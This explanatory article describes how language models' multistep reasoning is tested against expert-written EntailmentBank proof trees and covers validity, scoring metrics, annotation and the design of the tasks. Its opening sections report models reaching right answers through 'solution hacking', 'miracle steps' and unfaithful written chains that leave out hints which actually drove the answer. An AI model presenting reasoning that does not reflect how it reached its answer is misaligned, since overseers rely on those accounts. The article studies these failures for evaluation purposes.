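# Testing whether a language model's multistep reasoning is valid, using expert-written proof trees

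## What an entailment tree is and what "valid" means

An entailment tree is an argument laid out as a branching diagram of plain sentences. Known facts are at the ends of the branches, the conclusion is at the top, and every sentence except the known facts follows from the sentences directly below it. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, the first dataset of multistep trees of this kind, which trained annotators wrote for school science questions. Researchers use such expert-written trees, known as gold trees, to test large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model builds its own tree for the same conclusion, and a program compares it with the gold tree.

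### Why a right answer is not enough

People usually measure a language model by the share of questions it answers correctly, which ignores how it reached the answers. A model can recall an answer from its training text, guess it, or make two mistakes that cancel out. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) counted correct answers that came from flawed reasoning on hard physics problems. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write numbered solutions to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the right answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained a false step.

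That count is somewhat uncertain. Where physicists and a separate review by language models covered the same cases, they agreed on whether the solution contained an error only 79% of the time, and an author decided the final label for 16 of the 24. A step also counted as an error only if it made a false claim, so a plausible assertion with no argument behind it did not count.

Models with similar answer scores can differ greatly in their ability to write valid proofs. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had former mathematics olympiad contestants and national finalists read the solutions behind models' right answers. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now old models, had similar answer scores. Once the judges also required a valid proof, Gemini's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

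A flawed argument can still reach the right answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted a small model's flawed solutions into six kinds. One is numerical coincidence, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, which is correct. In another, the error doesn't affect the final answer, as when a solution finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks only for the absolute value.

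One kind of flaw, which they call a miracle step, is a sudden jump to the correct result with no derivation. They suspected that the model had memorised these results, so they barred it from writing any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. In one of the contests they used, answers run from 0 to 999, so even 64 different random picks would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The model clearly had some information about the answer before it wrote any reasoning, but the test cannot distinguish a memorised answer from a good guess.

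Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for a broader failing they call solution hacking, which means guessing, searching or recalling where a problem calls for a derivation. Experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions, and the researchers used those labels to tune a panel of language models to detect hacking. Across eleven models, the panel flagged between 8.2% and 44.1% of the right answers. Among all solutions, right or wrong, it flagged 2.2% on textbook problems, 28.3% on contest problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. The panel had more misses than false alarms, so these figures are more likely too low than too high.

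A hack can still be a valid argument, though. In one case a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the search replaced the intended number theory. But the matching product proves the answer correct, since a number has only one factorisation into primes. An argument is invalid when it contains a step that does not follow, whether or not it uses the intended method.

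### Truth, validity and faithfulness

A conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is terrible. For example, "Some dogs are canines" is true however badly someone argues for it.

Premises are true or false in the same way. If a chain begins from "Einstein was born in 1889", it has a false premise (the year was 1879), even if all the arithmetic that follows is correct. In tests of written reasoning, the standard for a premise is often the supplied text. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), calls agreement with that text groundedness and distinguishes it from validity. Its example is the false claim that Einstein died in 1965. The claim is ungrounded if the question gives the year as 1955, and invalid if the earlier steps state that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, because those premises lead to 1955.

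Validity is a property of the step from premises to conclusion. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, illustrate this with short syllogisms. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid, assuming canines exist, although its conclusion is absurd. "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; therefore some dogs are canines" is invalid even though all three sentences are true, because the premises would also be true in a world where no dog was a canine.

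People can confuse these properties, and so can some models. When Bertolazzi and colleagues asked the open model Qwen2.5-32B for an immediate verdict, it recognised every valid syllogism with a true conclusion but only 61% of the valid ones with a false conclusion. Letting it reason in writing first raised the 61% to 93%. A human reader who knows the answer can make the same mistake, which is a reason to hide the answer. For *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), annotators judged the steps of 2,598 model responses without seeing the submitted answer or the correct one.

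The remaining property is faithfulness, which is whether the written chain reflects how the model reached its answer. Suppose a misleading hint in a question changes the model's answer, and the model then writes an argument that never mentions the hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a shortcut from the question to the answer that bypasses the written reasoning. Every step in such an argument might still be valid. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 definition of a faithful interpretation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Lee and Hockenmaier found that most papers instead use the word for consistency with the question and the earlier steps. There is good evidence that chains can be unfaithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. *Legibility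 is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews tests in which models followed hints without mentioning them, and others in which a model kept writing long after it had settled on its answer.

A gold tree can be used to check a model's conclusion, premises and steps. Its top sentence combines a question with the correct answer, its starting facts come from the supplied text, and experts have checked its inferences. It can't be used to check faithfulness, which is whether the model reached its answer through the reasoning it wrote down. A model could take the answer from memory and then write a flawless tree, and comparing that tree with the gold tree wouldn't reveal this.

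### Strict validity and textual entailment

Logicians call a step valid when no possible situation makes all its premises true and its conclusion false. Hardly any ordinary explanations meet that standard without a lot of extra wording, so EntailmentBank's annotators used a looser one from research on textual entailment. The conclusion must be something that "a person would typically infer", a phrase Dalvi and colleagues borrow. For example, one step goes from "an animal's shell is usually hard" and "something hard can be used for protection" to "an animal's shell is usually hard for protection". Most readers will accept this step, though a logician will object that the premises don't establish what the hardness of a shell is for.

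An inference can meet either standard and fail the other. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) built a test from ten patterns of inference that cover all the combinations. Four of their examples, slightly shortened, illustrate these combinations.

| Inference | Would a reader draw it? | Valid in standard logic? |
|---|---|---|
| It is raining. If it rains, the ground is wet. So the ground is wet. | Yes | Yes |
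| You may have cake or fruit. So you may have cake. | Yes | No |
| 2 + 2 does not equal 5. So if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. | No | Yes |
| It is raining. So it is raining and it is cold. | No | No |

People commonly infer from "you may have cake or fruit" that they may have cake. This inference is invalid in the standard logic of permission, where "you may have cake or fruit" is true even if only fruit is allowed. The blue car inference is valid in classical logic because an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its first half is false.

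The choice of standard matters when a language model does the judging. Ozeki and colleagues tested four open models trained to reason at length before answering, and found that they tended to apply the formal rules. On the blue-car pattern, the models almost never gave the everyday verdict, and instructions to judge by common sense only partly helped. The test has just 20 items per pattern, and the everyday labels come from the researchers' own classification rather than a poll of ordinary readers. Still, a model that applies the formal rules to a tree written for ordinary readers could well reject steps that are acceptable by the everyday standard.

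A step in an entailment tree is valid if a careful reader would draw its conclusion from its premises, and a tree is valid if all its steps are. Someone can therefore check a large tree one step at a time, looking only at a sentence and the sentences directly beneath it.

If every step in a chain is strictly valid and the starting facts are true, the conclusion must be true. Under the looser standard, where each step is only very likely to hold, the conclusion can still be false, and the risk grows with the number of steps. Suppose that at each step the conclusion is true in 95% of the cases where the premises are true. Starting from true facts, the conclusions of three such steps in a row are all true in only about 86% of cases (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), and those of ten steps in about 60%.

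### A small tree about a mirror

The tree below explains why sunlight bounces off a mirror. Its first step adapts an example from Dalvi and colleagues. The question might be "A student shines sunlight onto a mirror. What happens to the sunlight?" and the answer "it is reflected".

| Label | Sentence | Role |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | A mirror is a kind of reflective object. | Leaf |
| s2 | When light hits a reflective object, the light is reflected. | Leaf |
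| s3 | Sunlight is a kind of light. | Leaf |
| s4 | A student shines sunlight onto a mirror. | Leaf |
| i1 | When light hits a mirror, the light is reflected. | Intermediate conclusion |
| i2 | When sunlight hits a mirror, the sunlight is reflected. | Intermediate conclusion |
| h | The sunlight is reflected. | Hypothesis (root) |

The leaves are the starting facts, which the tree takes as given. The root is the single sentence at the top. It has the name hypothesis because it is what the tree has to prove, and it usually restates a question and its answer as one sentence. The intermediate conclusions are new sentences: each follows from earlier ones and then serves as a premise in its turn. A step is one inference, a set of premises together with the single conclusion drawn from them. This tree has three, and a linear notation puts each on its own line, with "&" for "and" and "->" for "entails":

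```
s1 & s2 -> i1
i1 & s3 -> i2
i2 & s4 -> h
```

The notation lists the steps from the leaves towards the root, and each intermediate conclusion appears as the result of one step before a later step uses it as a premise. Dalvi and colleagues use the same scheme but also require the model to write out each intermediate conclusion where it first appears, as in "s1 & s2 -> i1: when light hits a mirror, the light is reflected", because that sentence is not in the supplied text and the model has to compose it.

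All three steps are valid by the reader's standard. The first two also meet the strict standard if the sentences are about all mirrors and all light. The third falls just short of it, because i2 is about sunlight that hits a mirror, while in s4 a student shines sunlight onto one. A theorem prover would need another premise connecting "shines onto" with "hits", though a human reader would not notice the gap.

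Readers can also accept an invalid step because they supply a missing premise without noticing. For example, the step "s2 & s3 -> i2" leaves out s1. The premises are a fact about how light behaves at reflective objects and the fact that sunlight is light, and the conclusion is about sunlight at a mirror. All three sentences are true, but the premises don't mention mirrors, so the conclusion doesn't follow unless the reader adds that a mirror is reflective. A checker has to judge whether the conclusion follows from the stated premises alone, which is harder when they know the conclusion is true.

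### Precision, recall and F1

A program compares a model's tree with a gold tree by counting the leaves, steps or intermediate conclusions they have in common. For each kind of item, precision is the share of the model's items that are also in the gold tree, and recall is the share of the gold tree's items that the model produced.

Say that a gold tree has eight leaves and a model's tree has five, four of which are among the eight. Precision is 4/5, or 0.80, since one of the model's choices was wrong. Recall is 4/8, or 0.50, since the model missed half of what it needed. F1 combines the two in a single number, their harmonic mean:

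F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here, F1 is 2 × 0.80 × 0.50 / 1.30, or about 0.62. F1 ranges from 0, when the two sets have no items in common, to 1, when they are identical.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, which makes the score harder to game. A model that is given 30 sentences and uses them all as leaves has a recall of 1, because the 30 include all eight gold leaves, but its precision is 8/30, or about 0.27. The ordinary average of the two is 0.63, almost the same as the 0.65 of the model that chose five leaves with some care. The first model's F1 is 0.42, compared with 0.62 for the careful model.

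## Writing the expert trees and checking that they are valid

A gold tree is a fair standard only if its steps are valid, which depends on who wrote it and under what rules. The trees in EntailmentBank explain answers to multiple-choice questions from ARC, a collection of 7,787 science exam questions for pupils aged about 8 to 14, drawn from twelve US states. Dalvi and colleagues picked 1,840 of these questions at random and had annotators write one tree for the correct answer to each.

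### How the annotators worked

The annotators took their starting facts from WorldTree, an older collection of explanations for the same kind of question. *WorldTree* (Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues, 2018) explained each answer with short sentences from a shared store, such as "water is a kind of liquid". *WorldTree V2* (Xie, Thiem and colleagues, 2020) expanded the store to 9,216 facts and the number of explained questions to 5,114. Each explanation is a list, averaging about six sentences and running to as many as 16. The list doesn't show which sentences combine or what follows from them, so EntailmentBank's annotators had to add that structure.

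Three graduate and undergraduate students wrote the trees. They were experts in the sense that they were trained for the task, and the science is simple enough that they didn't need doctorates. For each question, a web tool showed the annotator a ranked pool of facts that might be relevant. Two classifiers, trained on WorldTree to predict which facts explain which questions, each chose 20 candidates, and another model ranked them.

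The annotator first sorted the promising facts into categories such as "core" and "grounding". A grounding fact, such as "a mirror is a kind of reflective object" in the mirror tree, connects a general principle to the particular thing in the question. The annotator then built the tree upwards from the leaves. Each step involved writing a sentence that followed from a few facts and using it in the next step, until a conclusion answered the question.

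If the pool lacked a fact, the annotator wrote it. Some of these facts were scientific, and others described the situation in the question, like "a student shines sunlight onto a mirror". Xie and colleagues estimated that their store covered only 30% to 55% of the facts needed for school science exams, so gaps in the science were to be expected.

The annotators had five rules to follow:

- Each step is valid by the everyday standard.
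- Each step makes a single inference, such as putting two facts together or applying one rule.
- The tree is explicit. The informal goal was to include everything a young child would need to know to answer the question.
- The tree is compositional, meaning that it builds complex conclusions out of simpler facts.
- The tree is relevant: it ends in the question and its answer, restated as one sentence.

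A different annotator then reviewed every step of each finished tree and suggested edits. This review was the main check on validity, but it is hard to know how well it worked because Dalvi and colleagues don't report how often reviewers objected to a step. They also don't report how often two annotators would have written the same tree.

Jansen and colleagues had run into the same difficulty with WorldTree. A question has many correct explanations, people word the same fact differently, and some annotators go into more detail than others, so low agreement needn't mean that anyone is wrong. They relied on review instead of agreement. The original annotator checked each explanation twice, then made the changes a second annotator suggested. The review took about a third of the total time.

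Writing and checking the trees is slow. Each EntailmentBank tree took about 20 minutes to write and review, and the whole dataset took about 600 paid hours. Jansen and colleagues also spent about 60 hours training each WorldTree annotator.

### What the trees contain

The 1,840 trees have 5,881 steps in total. The average tree has 3.2 steps and 7.6 sentences. Each step produces one new sentence, so about 4.4 of the 7.6 sentences are leaves, and a typical step has two premises. In their introduction, Dalvi and colleagues give lower averages of 2.7 steps and 6.6 sentences, but 1,840 trees averaging 2.7 steps would have only about 4,970 steps, so the higher figures must be right.

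Half of the trees have only one or two steps, and the largest has 17. Of the 340 trees that Dalvi and colleagues set aside for testing models, 87 have a single step and therefore no intermediate conclusions.

Dalvi and colleagues sorted 100 random steps into six types, based on the reasoning each step requires. The examples below are shortened versions of theirs.

| Type of inference | Share of steps | Example |
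|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 42% | The first step of the mirror tree, which applies a fact about reflective objects to mirrors. |
| Applying a rule | 33% | If two species have similar characteristics, they may share an ancestor. Rhinoceroses and horses have similar characteristics. So they might share an ancestor. |
| Further specification or conjunction | 15% | An animal needs warmth to survive as winter comes. Thick fur can keep it warm. So thick fur can keep it warm as winter comes. |
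| Inferring a class from properties | 4% | A compound consists of at least two elements that have combined chemically. Sodium chloride consists of two such elements. So it is a compound. |
| Inheriting a property | 4% | The step about an animal's shell, which is hard and so can be used for protection. |
| Putting events in sequence | 3% | Translation follows transcription. Transcription takes genetic information from DNA to RNA, and translation takes it from RNA to proteins. So the information goes from DNA to RNA to proteins. |

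The shares add up to 101%, so at least one is slightly off, and a sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. Still, about three quarters of the steps substitute one term for another or apply a stated rule, and both kinds of step are easy to check.

Some of the other examples are less rigorous. The sodium chloride step is valid only if the first sentence is a definition. If it merely describes compounds, something else might be made of combined elements without being a compound. The step about fur is flawed because its first premise is unnecessary. If thick fur can keep an animal warm, it can do so as winter comes, whether or not the animal needs warmth to survive.

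### Step size, common knowledge and redundant premises

The rules leave a lot to the annotator's judgement, starting with the size of a step. The mirror tree has three steps, but an author could have put all four leaves into one:

```
s1 & s2 & s3 & s4 -> h
```

A reader would also accept a proof without the intermediate conclusions. It is quicker to write, but the reviewer has to work out the missing sentences mentally and can easily overlook a gap. Small steps are easier to judge, though the author has to write more sentences, each of which might be wrong.

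Limiting the size of a step doesn't determine the order of the steps. The mirror tree first applies the rule about light to mirrors and then narrows light to sunlight. It could equally well begin with "when sunlight hits a reflective object, the sunlight is reflected" and bring in the mirror afterwards. There are 26 ways to arrange four leaves in a tree, or 15 if every step has exactly two premises. Many of these arrangements contain inferences that nobody would draw, but often more than one is valid, and the gold tree records only the one its author wrote.

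A similar problem arises when a single sentence makes two claims. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested models on arguments from moral philosophy. One gold claim was that deception and breaking promises are both wrong. Models often split a claim like this in two, and the program that compared answers with the gold set could then give them zero, even though the two halves together made up the whole claim.

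Experts also have to decide how much common knowledge to write down. Jansen and colleagues illustrate this with the question of which characteristic would best help a tree survive the heat of a forest fire, to which the answer is thick bark. A science teacher needs only the fact that bark is a protective covering around the trunk and branches. A pupil may also need to know that thicker objects resist damage better. For a five-year-old, the explanation has to add that fire harms living things, that a tree is a living thing, and that protecting something means preventing harm. An even more detailed explanation would include first principles, such as the fact that protecting a living thing is good for its survival.

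Jansen and colleagues aimed for a level of detail between what a five-year-old could follow and first principles, because writing out first principles was too laborious. There is no obvious place to stop, since every added fact relies on others that a reader could ask for. Xie and colleagues found common knowledge one of the hardest and slowest parts to write, and their annotators needed a lot of training just to notice it. The team never tested whether a five-year-old could follow the results.

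Leaving too much out of a tree creates gaps between its steps, but including everything makes it long and tedious. Dalvi and colleagues could accept some tedium because they wanted a checkable derivation, and they left the question of how much to show a user for later work.

The remaining choice is whether to allow premises that the argument doesn't need. WorldTree had to allow them because it required every sentence in an explanation to share words with the question, the answer or another sentence. It added sentences such as "to add means to increase", which it called lexical glue, to make these links. The average explanation in the second version has 5.6 sentences, of which 1.3 are glue. The first version also had a category for background facts, such as "matter is made of molecules" in an explanation of boiling.

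*Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022), an analysis of WorldTree, sets both kinds aside as not strictly required for the inference. That is fair for a human reader, who knows that adding to something increases it. A theorem prover, a program that checks arguments in formal logic, may well need the glue, because it treats "add" and "increase" as unrelated symbols until a premise connects them. Whether a premise is redundant therefore depends on the standard of validity.

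In strict logic, an extra premise can't make a valid step invalid, but it is a problem when the tree serves as an answer key. Suppose a gold tree has five leaves, one of them redundant, and a model proves the same conclusion from the other four. The model's leaf precision is 1 and its recall is 0.8, so its F1 is 0.89, but its AllCorrect score is 0. None of EntailmentBank's five rules forbids redundant premises, and the example about winter fur has one.

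### An audit of expert explanations

In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, Valentino and colleagues (2021) checked whether the explanations in three datasets were valid by the strict standard. The datasets were WorldTree; QASC, in which crowd workers explained science answers with two facts each; and e-SNLI, in which crowd workers explained, usually in one sentence, how one statement about a scene relates to another.

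An annotator translated the explanation into a set of logical formulas, translated the question and its answer into another formula, and worked out whether the set entailed that formula. If it did, the explanation was valid, and the annotator noted whether any premises were redundant. If it didn't, the annotator looked for a reasonable extra premise that would make the argument valid. If the annotator found none, the explanation either contained a simple logical error, such as reversing an "if" sentence, or had no discernible argument.

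| Verdict | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, with no redundant premises | 12.2% | 17.6% | 31.4% |
| Valid, with redundant premises | 26.5% | 7.8% | 31.4% |
| Missing a plausible premise | 38.8% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| Logical error | 6.1% | 17.6% | 9.8% |
| No discernible argument | 16.3% | 35.3% | 9.8% |
| **All valid explanations** | **38.8%** | **25.5%** | **62.7%** |

These figures come from the paper's table. The paper's text gives the share of invalid explanations in QASC as 62.74%, but the three invalid classes in the table add up to 74.51%.

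Only 38.8% of the WorldTree explanations were valid, and another 38.8% would have been valid with one more plausible premise. Only 6.1% had outright logical errors. Trained annotators wrote WorldTree and reviewed each other's work, which may be why it had fewer errors than QASC. The high score of e-SNLI is less impressive because its inferences are easier. In a typical one, the premise is that a woman is playing the violin, the conclusion is that she is playing an instrument, and the explanation is that a violin is an instrument.

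One of the logical errors in QASC is in an explanation that looks reasonable. The question is what group of animals chordates belong to, and the answer given is vertebrates. The explanation is that chordates and vertebrates both have a closed circulatory system. But two groups can share a feature without one belonging to the other. The conclusion is also false, since all vertebrates are chordates but some chordates, such as sea squirts, are not vertebrates.

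The percentages are rough estimates from small samples. Valentino and colleagues describe samples of 100 explanations per dataset, but the WorldTree percentages fit a sample of 49, with 19 valid explanations and 19 that lacked a premise. The other two columns each fit a sample of 51. If the 49 were a simple random sample, the true share of valid explanations in WorldTree could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 53%. But the researchers took equal numbers from each of nine topics, so rare topics are overrepresented.

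The verdicts also depend on who makes them. Two researchers in language processing and semantics judged the explanations, and both judged 20 of them to measure agreement. They chose the same class for 70% of the WorldTree explanations they both judged. The paper doesn't break down the disagreements, so some may have been only about redundancy. But translating English into logic involves many choices, and the same argument can be valid in one person's translation and invalid in another's.

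Valentino and colleagues also checked whether explanations ruled out the wrong answers. In 26.5% of the WorldTree cases, more than one answer was plausible and nothing in the explanation favoured the right one. The forest fire question asks which characteristic would *best* help the tree, but facts about bark can show only that thick bark helps. To show that it helps most, an explanation would need to compare it with large leaves, shallow roots and thin trunks.

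### The bean plant

Valentino and colleagues work through one WorldTree explanation in detail. In the question, students are studying bean plants, and all but one of four traits are affected by changes in the environment. The options are leaf colour, seed type, bean production and plant height, and the answer is seed type. The explanation has six sentences. Three are simple links: a bean plant is a plant, a plant is an organism, and "trait" means the same as "characteristic". The other three carry the argument. In simplified form, for any characteristic of a bean plant:

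1. If it is the seed type, it is inherited.
2. If it is inherited, it is not acquired.
3. If it is acquired, the environment affects it.

The conclusion to prove is that changes in the environment don't affect the seed type. Sentences 1 and 2 establish that seed type is not acquired. Sentence 3 covers only acquired characteristics, so it can't show that the environment leaves the others alone. (Compare "if it rains, the ground is wet": on a dry day, the ground might still be wet because someone watered it.) The argument needs the reverse of sentence 3:

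- If the environment affects a characteristic, the characteristic is acquired.

Valentino and colleagues accept this as a charitable reading of the original sentence, "an organism's environment affects that organism's acquired characteristics". People are often vague about the direction of a generalisation, and the author plausibly meant that the environment affects *only* acquired characteristics. On this reading, it follows that the environment doesn't affect the seed type.

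That still isn't the conclusion, which is about *changes* in the environment. In the formal version, an environment and a change in it are two different things, so the argument needs one more premise:

- If a change in the environment affects a characteristic, the environment affects it.

With this premise, the conclusion follows. Valentino and colleagues treat the premise as one the annotator forgot, so they classify the explanation as missing a plausible premise.

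The charitable reading makes the argument valid, but it does so by replacing a true sentence that was too weak for the argument with a stronger one that is false. A bean plant's height depends partly on its genes, and the question itself treats height as something the environment affects. But if the environment affects only acquired characteristics, and no inherited characteristic is acquired, then height can't be inherited at all. This problem can easily arise in school science, where many of the generalisations are useful simplifications.

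### Whether the audit applies to EntailmentBank

The audit covered WorldTree's explanations, not EntailmentBank's trees, so 38.8% is not an estimate of how many gold trees are valid. There is good reason to expect the trees to do better. Their writers have to state what follows at each step, and a reviewer then looks at each small set of premises with its conclusion. This makes a missing premise much easier to see than in a list, where a writer can put down six relevant facts and feel that they are enough.

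By the everyday standard, most readers would probably accept the premise about changes in the environment without seeing it written down, because it concerns only what the words mean. Leaving out a fact about the world, such as that mirrors are reflective, is more serious. EntailmentBank's annotators are supposed to write down such facts under the rule about a young child, but the line between word meaning and fact is not always clear, and two careful annotators could draw it differently.

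EntailmentBank does inherit one weakness from WorldTree, which is that some of the sentences are vague. Its annotators drew on WorldTree's store of facts, where authors had to reuse existing facts when they could. For example, "An animal is a kind of organism" appears in 179 explanations. A vague sentence in the store, like the one about acquired characteristics, can therefore become a leaf in many trees and weaken a step in each.

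### Later checks and newer collections

Translating explanations into logic by hand is slow and requires trained people, so later researchers have had language models do it. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (2024) introduced Explanation-Refiner, in which a model translates an explanation into the formal language of Isabelle, a proof assistant, and drafts a proof. If the proof fails, the system revises the explanation and tries again. It can also identify sentences that the proof doesn't need.

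*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) applies the same approach to WorldTree and QASC. In one WorldTree example, the statement to prove is that a forest fire would cause deer to die or leave a woodland. The explanation includes the facts that a wildfire is a natural disaster and that natural disasters *can* cause animals to leave an environment. By themselves, those two facts show only that the deer might leave. Isabelle accepted the explanation after one round of revision.

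In a proof of this kind, the prover can check what follows from a formula, but someone still has to check that the formula matches the sentence it translates. In an example from QASC, the system translated "proteins are sometimes coats of a virus" into a formula which means that at least one protein coats at least one virus. That is a reasonable reading of "sometimes", but it is too weak to support a claim about any particular virus.

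Newer collections of arguments go beyond school science, but they were built in different ways and not all of them record whether the arguments are valid. *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues, 2025) made a test from seven collections of human arguments in which annotators had marked which statements support which. The scientific collection has 8,069 of these links and the medical one has 2,290.

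The test distinguishes linked premises, which support a conclusion only together, from convergent premises, which each support it independently. An entailment tree has no separate notation for convergent premises, so an author with two independent reasons has to choose one or combine them in a single step. The links in these collections also show only that one statement supports another, which is weaker than entailment, and in real arguments the support is often far from conclusive.

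The moral arguments that Kierans and colleagues used are closer to gold trees, but a language model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote them and experts only reviewed them. The model extracted arguments from articles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and restated their premises and conclusions. About two thirds passed the review. The reviewers rejected the rest because the paraphrase was unfaithful, the premises didn't justify the conclusion, or the conclusion was trivial given the premises. Reviewing arguments takes less work than writing them, but Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers can only remove bad arguments and don't add the ones that the model missed.

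Review can also miss redundant premises. One of the benchmark's sample arguments concludes that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value. Its first premise is that, if only pleasure and pain mattered, it would be irrational to refuse a machine that guaranteed a lifetime of pleasant experiences. Its second is that refusing is not irrational. Together they show that something besides pleasure and pain matters. The third premise is that refusing is rational because friendship, knowledge and achievement have intrinsic value apart from the pleasure they bring. This premise already contains the conclusion, so the first two are unnecessary, and anyone who doubted the conclusion would doubt this premise for the same reason.

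## Setting the task and scoring the model's tree

A gold tree records only one way to prove its hypothesis. If a model could use any fact it knew, its tree would rarely match the gold tree, even if every step was valid. Dalvi and colleagues therefore supply a set of sentences that includes the gold leaves, and the model has to take its leaves from that set. They treat the gold tree as the only valid tree that the sentences allow, apart from reordering of steps and premises. They acknowledge that this is an approximation, but it lets a program judge a tree just by comparing it with the gold tree.

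### The three tasks

In each of EntailmentBank's three tasks, the model receives a question, the correct answer and the hypothesis its tree has to prove. This tests proof writing separately from finding the answer. The tasks differ in which other sentences the model receives.

| Task | Supplied sentences | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gold leaves only | Combine the sentences in a sensible order and write the intermediate conclusions |
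| 2 | The gold leaves mixed with distractors | The same, after choosing the leaves |
| 3 | A corpus of about 12,000 sentences | The same, after finding the leaves |

Task 1 isolates the structure of the argument, because a model can choose the leaves perfectly (a leaf F1 of 1) by using every sentence. A model that always puts all the sentences into a single step will match every gold tree that has only one step. This strategy would produce a perfect tree for 26% of the test questions, compared with 35% for the best model that Dalvi and colleagues trained.

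In Task 2, the model must also choose the leaves. Dalvi and colleagues say it is given 30 sentences, but they also say they add 15 to 20 distractors to an average of 4.4 leaves, which makes about 19 to 24. Yang, Deng and Chen used the same data in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (2022) and report that there are always 25 sentences. Hong, Zhang and colleagues print some examples in full in *METGEN* (2022), and these also have 25, so 25 is probably right.

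There are 12,650 ways to choose four sentences out of 25, and many distractors are on the right topic. In one METGEN example, the question is which phase of the moon follows a waxing gibbous. The gold tree uses three sentences, and the distractors include "the moon orbits the earth" and "the moon reflects sunlight towards the earth". A distractor is a sentence that the gold tree doesn't use, but another valid proof could use it.

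A model that is given the hypothesis can borrow from the conclusion it is supposed to prove. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the hypothesis is that the next new moon will occur on June 30. The premises are that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that a phase recurs after 28 days. Dalvi and colleagues' model concluded that the next new moon would occur "28 days after June 2", although neither premise mentions June. Some researchers have hidden the hypothesis while the model writes its intermediate conclusions, but the model then tends to write valid steps that are irrelevant to the hypothesis.

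A harder version of the test restores the wrong options from each multiple-choice question, so the model has to choose an answer as well as prove it. A program can't score a tree for a wrong answer, since there is no gold tree to compare it with. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used this version in *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning* and had three students judge a sample of the trees.

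### Why the full corpus also tests retrieval

The corpus in Task 3 consists of the WorldTree store and the scientific facts that EntailmentBank's annotators added. Dalvi and colleagues built their model on T5, an older Google language model that could read only a short input, so they used a separate program, called a retriever, to select sentences for it. The retriever ranked the sentences by their relevance to the question and answer, then passed on the top 25. On average, these 25 included 66.1% of the gold leaves.

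The METGEN team used the same retrieved sentences and found that at least one gold leaf was missing from them in 68% of cases. Even a model that reasoned perfectly could therefore match the whole gold tree in at most 32% of cases. A low score on Task 3 might mean that the model reasons badly or that the retriever missed a fact.

Retrievers miss facts partly because some of the facts a proof needs have little in common with the question. For example, one question asks why mosquitoes move towards carbon dioxide, and the answer is that it helps them find food. The gold tree includes the fact that mosquitoes eat animal blood, which a search for "carbon dioxide" and "food" could easily miss. Some later systems search in stages. The 2023 system from Hong and colleagues can use an intermediate conclusion as its next query to look for facts that become relevant only partway through the proof.

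Missing sentences also change what the model has to do. The sentences in Tasks 1 and 2 always contain a complete proof, and Dalvi and colleagues reused their Task 2 model for Task 3 without further training, so none of its training examples lacked a premise. When a premise is missing, the model should answer that the hypothesis can't be proved from these sentences, but the task doesn't offer that option. A tree with a gap can still earn partial credit for its leaves.

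Some leaves aren't in the corpus, because they describe the situation in the question, as s4 does in the mirror tree. The full task requires the model to write these facts. Dalvi and colleagues' system didn't try to write them, so it couldn't produce a perfect tree for any question that needed such a fact.

Researchers can separate reasoning from retrieval by giving each system the same retrieved sentences. Yang and colleagues and the METGEN team both used the 25 sentences that the original retriever chose, so any difference between their scores came from how the systems built trees. Separate scores for the questions where the retriever found every gold leaf would also help.

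Dalvi and colleagues' system uses a retriever, but the task doesn't require one, so a model that can read the whole corpus can do without it. If the sentences average ten words, the corpus has about 120,000 words, which many current models can read at once. The model would still have to pick out four or five sentences from 12,000, so Task 3 would remain partly a test of search.

### Removing near-duplicates of the gold leaves

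A large corpus often contains the same fact more than once. Suppose a corpus has both "a mirror is a kind of reflective object", which is leaf s1 in the mirror tree, and "mirrors are reflective". A model could reasonably use either. But the scoring program identifies leaves by their labels, not their meaning, so a tree with the second sentence would lose credit for the leaf and for the step that used it. For each question, Dalvi and colleagues therefore remove the few sentences that resemble the gold leaves.

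This doesn't eliminate every alternative. The corpus might also contain "a mirror has a shiny surface" and "objects with shiny surfaces are reflective", which together establish s1, though neither is very similar to it. Dalvi and colleagues accept that their method isn't foolproof, and they don't say how similar a sentence has to be before they remove it. Removing sentences also makes the search somewhat artificial, because each question has its own edited corpus and the editor has to know the gold leaves in advance.

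### Asking for a fixed format

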